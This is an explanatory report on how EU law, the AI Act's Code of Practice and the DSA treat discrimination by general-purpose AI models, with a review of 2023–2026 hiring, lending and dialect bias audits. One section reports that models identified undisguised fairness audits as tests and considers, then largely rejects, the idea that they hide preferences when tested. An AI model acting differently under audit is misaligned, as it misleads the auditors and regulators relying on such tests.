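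The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that December, still lists "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. Its two examples are organisations using models widely for important automated decisions, and companies building applications on a model and so passing its discriminatory patterns on to many products. The draft excludes deliberate misuse of a model and the lawful exercise of free expression from this category.

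This draft also introduced a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", but kept discrimination on the mandatory list. The second list covered other fundamental-rights risks, such as violations of privacy, and mentioned harm from model "bias" under the heading of infrastructure and reliability. This may be why some later accounts wrongly describe discrimination as an optional risk under the draft.

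In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous models. It moved "risk to non-discrimination" to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". A signatory had to assess a risk on this second list only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

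The experts said they had narrowed the list to risks that were specific in this sense. They still considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

The definition in the Act had not changed between the two drafts. In December, the experts published the considerations behind their choice of mandatory risks. The first was whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and another was whether developers were in a position to assess it. With these in mind, they included discrimination on the list, but they removed it three months later. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but the same people reached opposite results under the same definition within a few months, so their later reading is hardly the only one the words allow.

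The final version of July 2025 partly reversed the change. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always include the four specified risks, which are the same as in the third draft. They must also list other risks that could come from the model and be systemic, starting from the general types in Appendix 1. As Hacker and colleagues report, one of those types is risk to fundamental rights, and the appendix also names discrimination in its account of the sources of systemic risk.

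### What a signatory must do about discrimination

A developer that has signed the Code must consider fundamental rights in this exercise. It has to consider what is known about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and findings from monitoring after release. It also has to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code mentions literature reviews and training data reviews among the ways to gather information about a risk, so a developer could hardly ignore a large published audit of its own model.

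The developer then analyses each risk on its list. According to Hacker and colleagues, Appendix 1 treats the three elements of Article 3(65) as essential characteristics of a systemic risk. Other characteristics, such as speed and difficulty of reversal, only contribute to the assessment.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model produces the same one-point callback gap as its previous model. The developer could accept that the bias may spread to thousands of employers and harm fundamental rights, but still conclude that the risk is not specific to the new model's capabilities. It would then have no further duty under this part of the Code after the analysis. Another developer with identical results could take the new model's wider use into account, as Hacker and colleagues do, and reach the opposite conclusion.

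That second developer would have to describe scenarios in which the harm occurs, test the model, estimate the risk and monitor it after release. It would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable and, if not, reduce it and assess it again. Every signatory must go through this process for the four specified risks.

Hacker and colleagues doubt that the indirect route will have much effect, because the Code concentrates so clearly on the specified risks. This is a prediction about how developers and the AI Office will behave. The text permits serious work on discrimination but does not require it.

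Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act either. Hacker and colleagues say signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". If a court interpreted systemic risk more broadly than the Code defines it, a developer could have followed the Code's procedure and still have broken the law.

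### The case for the narrow reading

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement that the experts who chaired the drafting issued with the final text. They say the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to it, and they asked the Commission to state that it would enforce the chapter's duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

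The wording is a strong argument that not every serious harm from a powerful model is a systemic risk. If every such harm were, the legislators could have left out the phrase about high-impact capabilities, and courts normally try to give each part of a legal definition some effect.

A practical argument supports the same side. If older and smaller models discriminate as much as the newest ones, a rule that covers only a handful of leading developers is a poor way to reduce discrimination. An employer could switch to a cheaper model outside the rules and treat its applicants no better. Rules based on how a model is used, such as those for high-risk hiring systems, would apply to both models.

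### The objections of 2025

The politicians who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading within weeks of the third draft. The European Parliament's lead negotiators, from several parties, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, in a letter published on 25 March 2025. They argued that the experts had confused whether the rules apply to a model, which depends on its capabilities or impact, with which risks its developer must then assess. In their view, the developer must assess all the systemic risks that the model poses, including those to fundamental rights. They said they had never intended to make this assessment voluntary, and that a code of practice cannot rewrite a law.

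The Commission's power to designate a model because of its impact supports their distinction. If the Commission designated a model mainly because millions of people used it, the model's most serious risks would probably come from its wide use. On the narrow reading, the developer might not have to assess those risks.

But the letter does not explain what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would mean on the negotiators' account. It quotes the parts of the definition about reach and fundamental rights and argues that a designated model's risks need no further narrowing by severity. The narrow reading depends on the link to capabilities rather than on severity. The negotiators' memory of what they agreed is useful evidence of the law's purpose, but it can't remove words from the text they adopted.

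CDT makes a better argument from the structure of the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. On the narrow reading, a developer might have to report unlawful discrimination after it happened, despite having had no duty to look for it beforehand. These rules can coexist, since laws often require people to report events that they had no duty to predict, but the reporting duty does suggest that the legislators saw discrimination as partly the developer's concern.

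CDT also argues that some discrimination meets the narrow test. If a model becomes more prejudiced against a dialect as it gets larger, at least that form of bias comes from the same increase in scale that makes the model more capable. Here CDT accepts the experts' interpretation and disputes only its application, so this argument is probably the easiest for a developer or regulator to act on without changing the Code.

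*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter signed by the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, expresses concern that companies would choose which risks to consider instead of searching for them. Under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks that the developer had identified, so they would have no obligation to add discrimination if the developer left it out.

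The signatories also answered the argument that the Code should build on safety frameworks that companies already used. They said that only one of the frameworks cited by the experts made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta and Google left bias and discrimination out of theirs. They had a point, because existing practice shows what companies have chosen to assess, and a legal duty is meant to add to that where necessary.

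These objections were to the third draft, and the final text addressed some of them. Signatories now have to consider risks to fundamental rights, which was optional in the third draft. But the final text did not return discrimination to the mandatory list, which was the central demand.

### Discrimination under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that regulates online platforms and search engines, deals with the question much more directly. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires those services to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on fundamental rights, and expressly names the right to non-discrimination.

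The DSA lists types of systemic risk rather than giving a general definition, and Hacker and colleagues think this works better than the AI Act's definition. A risk can count as systemic under the DSA even if the platform is not among the most technically advanced and nobody has shown a separate effect on the single market. The same EU legislature could therefore call discrimination a systemic risk without settling any of the questions that have divided readers of the AI Act. But critics cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that, without a definition, the meaning of systemic risk is open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms.

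Hacker and colleagues describe the DSA as concerned with risks that spread "horizontally" among a platform's users, and the AI Act with risks that spread "vertically" from a model into the products built on it. For example, if a very large platform uses a general-purpose model to decide who sees which vacancies, and the model shows engineering jobs mostly to men, the platform has to consider this in its risk assessment under Article 34 of the DSA. If a recruiting firm builds the same model into software that ranks applicants for thousands of employers, Article 34 does not apply, because the firm does not run a very large platform.

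This weakens the experts' claim that other laws would deal with the risks they had removed. CDT points out that a model's developer has duties under Article 34 of the DSA only if it also runs a large enough platform or search engine. Even then, its risk assessment may overlook the model. CDT cites an early analysis of the first DSA reports, which warned that platforms had concentrated on risks created by users and paid less attention to the design of their own services and algorithms.

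When a large platform contains a general-purpose model, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the platform's risk management under the DSA also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus, the Commission went further and proposed that its DSA team alone conduct advance investigations of these combined services. This could help address discrimination, because the DSA explicitly mentions it, but only if the team examined how the model behaves as well as what the platform's users post.

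### The position in late 2026

EU law requires very large platforms to assess discrimination and places a weaker, conditional duty to do so on developers of the most capable models. Article 3(65) still governs the developers' duty, and the wording of Recital 110 is unchanged. The Code of July 2025 was the version in use when Hacker and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026, and they described its compromise as provisional.

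In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission favours a narrow view of high-impact capabilities, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models, so the meaning of "systemic risk" has financial consequences.

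The AI Office could strengthen the duty without a new Code. Signatories must take into account relevant information that the Office sends them or publishes, so it could point them to particular evidence of discrimination and expect their analysis to include it. A fuller revision would take longer. The experts recommended reviewing the Code every two years, which would put the first review in 2027.

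Hacker and colleagues want legislators to amend the Act by removing the requirement of an effect on the single market and no longer defining systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. The law could still limit the duties to certain developers, for example by computing power, company size or a model's release date. That would be an explicit choice about whom to regulate, and would not imply that older or smaller models cannot cause systemic harm. Until then, they suggest guidelines or a new recital to clarify that effects on the market include effects on fundamental rights. This would remove one obstacle to treating discrimination as a systemic risk, but a developer could still argue that its newest model is no more biased than the previous one.

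## What audits find when only the applicant's name changes

In a correspondence audit, researchers write applications to suit job vacancies and send out copies that differ only in a cue to the applicant's group, usually the name. They choose names that are much more common in one group than in another and compare how often each group gets a callback. Because the researchers assign the names, differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in callbacks. A gap can still arise by chance, so detecting a small one takes thousands of applications.

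Models are easier to audit than people. A recruiter who receives the same résumé under two names may notice, but a model that receives each copy in a separate request has no access to the other. Researchers can therefore compare its answers to the two copies.

The usual human baseline is an experiment published in 2022, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Keita and colleagues report that the contact rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for distinctively Black names, while Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Either figure means roughly two fewer contacts per hundred applications.

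### Fourteen models and the same 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues copied this design as closely as they could. They drew entry-level vacancies to match the mix of companies in the human experiment and wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 vacancies, or 24,024 pairs. For thirteen of the fourteen models, they also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo's surplus of 510 pairs in favour of white candidates amounts to a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Only one candidate got a callback in 1,396 pairs. If race made no difference, these pairs should divide about evenly, with 698 on each side and a typical deviation of about 19. The actual deviation was 255, far too large for chance. The four pairs for each vacancy are not fully independent, so the researchers also resampled whole vacancies, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

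In the table, positive gaps favour white candidates or men, and negative gaps favour Black candidates or women. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Called back | Race gap (points) | Split pairs, white to Black | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 to 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 871 to 904 | +0.11* |
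| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | 428 to 467 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 1,382 to 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 1,099 to 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 to 1,016 | −0.03* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 to 881 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 to 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 to 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 to 571 | −0.41 |
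| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 to 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 to 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 to 895 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 to 2,183 | −0.84 |

All thirteen of the later models called back Black candidates at least slightly more often, and the gap was statistically significant in nine. Testing many models makes a false alarm more likely, and under a stricter threshold that allows for this, the gap was no longer significant for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, leaving seven. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, or nine under the stricter threshold.

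Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the racial gap from field experiments, but this is true only in percentage points. The model called back 91% of all candidates, so the rates were about 92% for white and 90% for Black candidates, an impact ratio of roughly 0.98. The ratio was about 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human employers. An employer with few interview slots would need a stricter screen, under which the race gap could be larger or smaller. The one result below the old 0.8 threshold is a gender gap in Claude 3 Haiku, which called back about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79.

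The claim that bias reversed between model generations rests on a single model from 2023. OpenAI's models fit the claim, with a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white candidates in May 2023, 0.61 in favour of Black candidates in July 2024, and no clear gap in March 2026. But two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024 differ by even more. The smaller one favoured Black candidates by 3.01 points, and the larger one showed no clear gap. An employer may therefore change the outcome as much by choosing a cheaper model from the same developer as by waiting three years for a new release.

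### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Earlier audits disagreed even when they tested the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight, of which two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite and two found a mixture. Lukk suspected that the form of the question explained the disagreement, and tested this with 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The appeals were modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns and used names that signalled four racial groups and two sexes.

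Fourteen models judged the appeals in several ways. When they rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants on average, or about one place lower in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants may also have placed slightly lower, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. The same models could therefore appear to favour Asian claimants when rating appeals singly and to penalise them when ranking appeals together.

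In a third task the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimant's name, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the racial comparison harder to spot, the average gap between white claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests understate bias when the comparison is obvious.

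Part of that increase may be noise. The dollar figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Such differences can't occur when a model splits the money equally, but they occur easily when the appeals describe different situations. Race also mattered much less than the claimant's story. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had caused it.

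### Five newer models in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that the law regulates more closely. They gave 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, each under 40 names, to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. The models rated these cases, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. Including several additional checks, the researchers sent 40,726 requests.

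The plan set out 36 comparisons: three fields, three question formats, and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). With that many tests at the usual 5% level, one or two should look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, none showed a significant gap, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear in any field. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference between Black and white candidates was 0.2 percentage points, and its confidence interval extended no further than half a point in either direction. A gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's is therefore very unlikely for these five models on average, at least with these résumés and instructions.

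A study can miss a gap that exists, so Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. They used the gap sizes from Lukk's results, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. For hiring, they could rule out both, though the ranking result needed 3,000 extra requests, which they added after seeing that the original sample was too small to settle the question. In lending and triage, the rating gaps between Black and white applicants were also clearly smaller than Lukk's. The ranking tests in those two areas were less precise and could easily have missed a gap of 0.13 positions in lending or 0.23 in triage, so a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported could still exist there.

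The ratings still slightly favored Black applicants. Black job candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white candidates with the same résumé, about half of Lukk's figure, and four of the five models rated them higher. Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher. Neither difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but both are in the same direction as Lukk's ratings and the callbacks in Gao and colleagues' audit. The three audits therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. When newer models judge one named person at a time, the audits mostly find either no gap or a slight advantage for Black names.

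### Obvious tests and the order of the list

The five models easily identified an undisguised audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what it was for. When the request contained one application under four names, the models always chose "fairness test" from a list of options, and they gave that answer 89% of the time without a list. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time.

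The models also declared a tie every time the four candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often as when only the names differed. The ties therefore don't establish that models hide their preferences when they detect a test. The models may instead be treating identical applications as identical, as a fair recruiter should. Either way, a tie can't show whether a model would discriminate between candidates who also differ in other ways.

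Comparisons among candidates of varying quality are more informative. When the models were asked to describe such a request in their own words, they called it a fairness test only 2% of the time. When given a list of options, they chose that description 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list evidently prompted the answer.

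The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although there isn't enough data to be certain that the order effect was larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found much stronger order effects in the opposite direction. Their four models chose the better of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the four chose it less than half the time when it came first. An order effect does not discriminate if the order is random, but it could cause a disparate impact if an employer lists candidates alphabetically, since surnames differ between ethnic groups.

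Auditors can also create a gap by mistake. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks on the wording of the instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 rating points lower. The researchers had accidentally assigned Black names to more of the weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference almost vanished.

### Why other audits of 2026 do find gaps

Several other studies from 2026 report clear gaps. They mostly used other models, stronger cues or different questions.

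The choice of question matters most for gender, because the same model can favor women in hiring and men in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put male and female names or pronouns on 120 real résumés and gave them to models of the GPT-4 era and earlier. The models were about 14% more likely to hire the women and rated them as better qualified, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women.

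Keita and colleagues also had models estimate salaries. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version of a résumé received a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This seems to contradict the callback results. For example, GPT-4o-mini called back women 1.85 percentage points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit, but it estimated $899 more for men when acting as a recruiter in Keita and colleagues' audit.

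But the male and female résumés in the pay study also differed in their descriptive words. When Keita and colleagues held those words constant, GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter showed no significant preference for men, so its pay gap came largely from the wording. When the DeepSeek model acted as the recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns alone still added $1,208 to pay. Gao and colleagues' DeepSeek model had favoured women, probably because their study asked about callbacks rather than pay, although the two studies may also have used different versions of the model.

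The race results in the pay study varied much more from model to model. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Llama showed none. The résumés also signalled race through memberships and languages, some of which an employer could reasonably value, so these gaps are harder to attribute to race than gaps in a test that changes only the name.

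*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used the most explicit cue, stating each candidate's race or gender outright and giving no qualifications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models, which anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a vacancy to the candidate. They then changed the wording of the job advert. One version welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, while the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

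| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty for non-white candidates. That accurately describes the change, but white candidates had the lowest average score under both adverts. For the six models together, the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given to the other groups. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones with the "cultural fit" advert.

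Adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" also lowered women's scores from 7.53 to 6.72, while men's scores barely changed and ended slightly higher, at 6.85. All these numbers probably overstate the effect in practice, because a model that knows only a candidate's race or gender has little else to respond to. The task was also to recommend jobs to people rather than to screen applicants for an employer.

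Some differences depend on the model. Roy and colleagues gave the same résumés and American names to four recent open models. Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups defined by ethnicity and gender, and the other three models showed none. Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score for one surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The researchers also compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes with other Indian surnames and found no significant difference in any of the four models.

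Audits that use bare instructions may miss gaps that appear with realistic ones. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring context produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. The 12-point difference is four times the largest race gap in Gao and colleagues' audit and is in the same direction as most of their results.

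### Decisions that change without favouring a group

GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable race gap, but its decision still changed with the applicant's name in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Only the white candidate got a callback in 871 of those pairs and only the Black candidate did in 904, so the two groups received nearly the same number of callbacks overall.

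*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern in almost a million résumé summaries. Four models summarised the same résumés under names signalling eight combinations of race and gender. The factual sentences barely changed, but the tone of the final sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job, sometimes did. Another model then scored each candidate's fit from 1 to 10.

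When the scoring model saw only the final sentence, no group was at a meaningful disadvantage, so a check of group averages would have approved this method. But with a pass mark of 6, two versions of the same candidate got different results in about 9% or 10% of comparisons, depending on the scoring model. When the model read the whole résumé, results differed less often, in about 3% to 6% of comparisons, but some racial groups consistently scored lower.

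Race is only part of the reason for these changes. Nghiem and colleagues ran the models twice with the same name and found that 72% to 88% of the cases that changed most between names were also unusually unstable when the name stayed the same. Most of these résumés were apparently so close to a boundary that almost anything could move them across it. Still, swapping names across racial groups caused large shifts more often than swapping them within one group, so race had some effect.

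A rejection that depends on a name is unfair to the applicant, whichever group does better on average. But these changes are weak evidence of a systemic harm. Although they all come from one model, they resemble the 10,000 unrelated errors, which hurt different groups and so leave no group worse off overall. An employer could address most of them by running each application several times and sending inconsistent cases to a person, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race.

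### The tilt that newer models share

The audits do not show a consistent gap against racial minorities across general-purpose models. The clearest such gap was in GPT-3.5-turbo, and in OpenAI's later models the race gap was reversed or too small to detect. Recent name tests therefore don't support the claim that these models systematically repeat the racial prejudice of human recruiters.

The case for a systemic harm doesn't depend on which group loses, however. Nine of the thirteen later models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured Black candidates over white ones by a statistically significant margin, and those nine come from eight developers. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B the gap was 1.04 points, almost the same as the hypothetical one-point gap that left a group of five million applicants with 50,000 fewer callbacks.

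The later models are biased in the same direction, so their biases add up even when employers use different models. If employers divided their applications equally among the thirteen later models, white applicants would receive about eight fewer callbacks per thousand applications than Black applicants with the same résumés. Hacker and colleagues write that systemic risk can arise at different levels, one of which is several models failing in the same way. This bias is a plausible, if modest, example.

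The average may not reflect actual hiring, because nobody knows how employers divide their applications among models and because it includes a small Llama model with by far the largest gap. Qwen3.5-397B was also one of the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, where the combined gap in hiring decisions was close to zero. The two audits used different résumés and instructions, so the tilt may appear only under certain conditions. Gao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the tilt comes from similar training methods at many companies, which would mean the models share a cause.

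The gap in favour of Black candidates has also not shrunk steadily over time. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, had the second-largest. An audit therefore describes the version tested, and finding no gap in one release is weak evidence that the next will have none.

Human recruiters are the realistic alternative to these models, and in the American field experiments they showed the opposite bias, favoring white names. If a model screens applications first and a recruiter then chooses among those that remain, the two biases could partly offset each other in the totals, but not for individual applicants. A white applicant whom the model rejects gains nothing from the recruiter's preference for white names, and a Black applicant who passes the screen can still lose out because of that preference.

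### Differences that a changed name leaves out

Name tests detect only direct discrimination, so a model could pass them all and still reject one group far more often because its members write different résumés.

In the pay study, Keita and colleagues held the name, title and pronouns constant and found that stereotypically male wording, such as "decisive" in place of "empathetic", raised the salary estimate by 1.03% to 2.85% in all eight combinations of model and role. If men describe themselves in such words more often than women do, a model whose estimates are unaffected by names will still give men higher ones. The size of the effect on real résumés is unclear because a language model generated the word lists and the researchers did not check them with human readers.

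Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they convey class and education too. They indicate even less about other protected traits. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which human employers discriminated against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. None of the audits described here varied the applicant's age or disability.

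## Bias through dialect, portrayal and quality of service

A model that treats all names alike may still treat applicants differently because of their grammar, which can reveal race or region. It may also give some users worse answers, or repeat stereotypes in text that isn't about any real person.

### The same sentence in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how it affects the output of twelve models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into Standard American English, and put both versions into prompts such as "A person who says this tends to be". They then compared the probabilities each model gave to continuations like "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned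 race. The results were broadly the same with a second set of tweets, which differed in content as well as dialect.

The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". For most models, these adjectives were more negative than any stereotype recorded in experiments on Americans since 1933. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's top answers included "passionate" and "intelligent".

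The dialect also affected decisions. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose death over a life sentence for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard American English speakers. These results show that a model's judgment of a person can depend on dialect, but they don't predict real sentences, because no court decides a case on a tweet.

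*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. Törnberg asked 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts. All 19 were less likely to call the text professional when it was in African American English, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also less likely to call the writer hireable, by 30.5 points on average, and this gap was statistically significant in 14 models.

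The answers about professional tone are the easiest to excuse, since professional tone is partly a matter of convention and a model's answers may reflect how employers would react. That excuse is weaker for intelligence, where the average gap was 18 points although both versions had the same content.

In the same study, by contrast, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models against the form of bias that auditors check most often, but did not test this. The dialect penalty was ten times as large as this small advantage for Black applicants, and an audit of names alone would have missed it.

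The total harm depends on how often dialect appears in the text that models use to judge people, which is unknown. Few people write formal applications in dialect, but it can appear in chat messages, interview transcripts or social media posts. If one in thirty Black applicants sent a screening model text in dialect, and the 30.5-point penalty carried over to callbacks, the average callback rate for Black applicants would fall by about one point. That is as large as the hypothetical one-point gap, but only those who wrote in dialect would bear the loss, and an advantage for other applicants with Black names could hide it in the group average.

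The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Törnberg made the dialect versions by adding features from a list, which may put more dialect features into a sentence than people normally use. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of features strengthened the stereotypes. However, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which artificially generated dialect understated the effects of real dialect.

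*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same 2,019 tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated the writing from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they rated each tweet separately, they favoured the standard version on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate margins. The margins generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates may therefore get more dialect bias than one who asks for separate scores.

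Dialect bias can be regional as well as racial. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 350 Wikipedia passages in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, with standard German versions. All ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, linked dialect writers to negative traits, and their decisions reflected this bias. Asked which of two writers should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker, they tended to choose the dialect writer for farm work. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. Regional dialect is not usually a protected trait, so a Bavarian speaker may have no discrimination claim where a speaker of African American English could argue disparate impact by race.

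The effect of a label seems to depend on whether it names a race or a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans favourably when the prompt named the group. Bui and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same in side-by-side comparisons. Developers may have trained models to speak well of racial groups without doing the same for dialects.

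### Whether developers can remove dialect bias

Common training methods have not removed this bias, and it was stronger in the larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-3, was trained on human feedback. When asked directly, it described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its hidden associations with the dialect were no better.

As a more direct remedy, Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. After training, the gap between the two versions shrank for six of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets separately, but grew for eight when it compared them side by side.

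These results complicate the case for treating dialect bias as systemic. All 19 of Törnberg's models shared the bias, so an employer could not escape it by switching between them, which supports the case. But the case is weaker because nobody has yet shown a correction that works in all the ways deployers use a model.

### Associations that direct questions miss

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden bias about many more groups. They began with GPT-4, which did well on standard tests. For instance, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4's answer correctly stated this 98% of the time.

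They then adapted a psychological test of word associations. The model received a list of words and had to assign each one to one of two groups. The score adds two shares and subtracts one:

bias = (share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were humanities and arts subjects, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

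Bai and colleagues repeated this with eight models of the GPT-4 era and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They also tested the models on decisions that matched the stereotypes. In one, the model had to invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The average bias was significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. It usually disadvantaged the marginalised group, but on sexual orientation the models favoured gay people.

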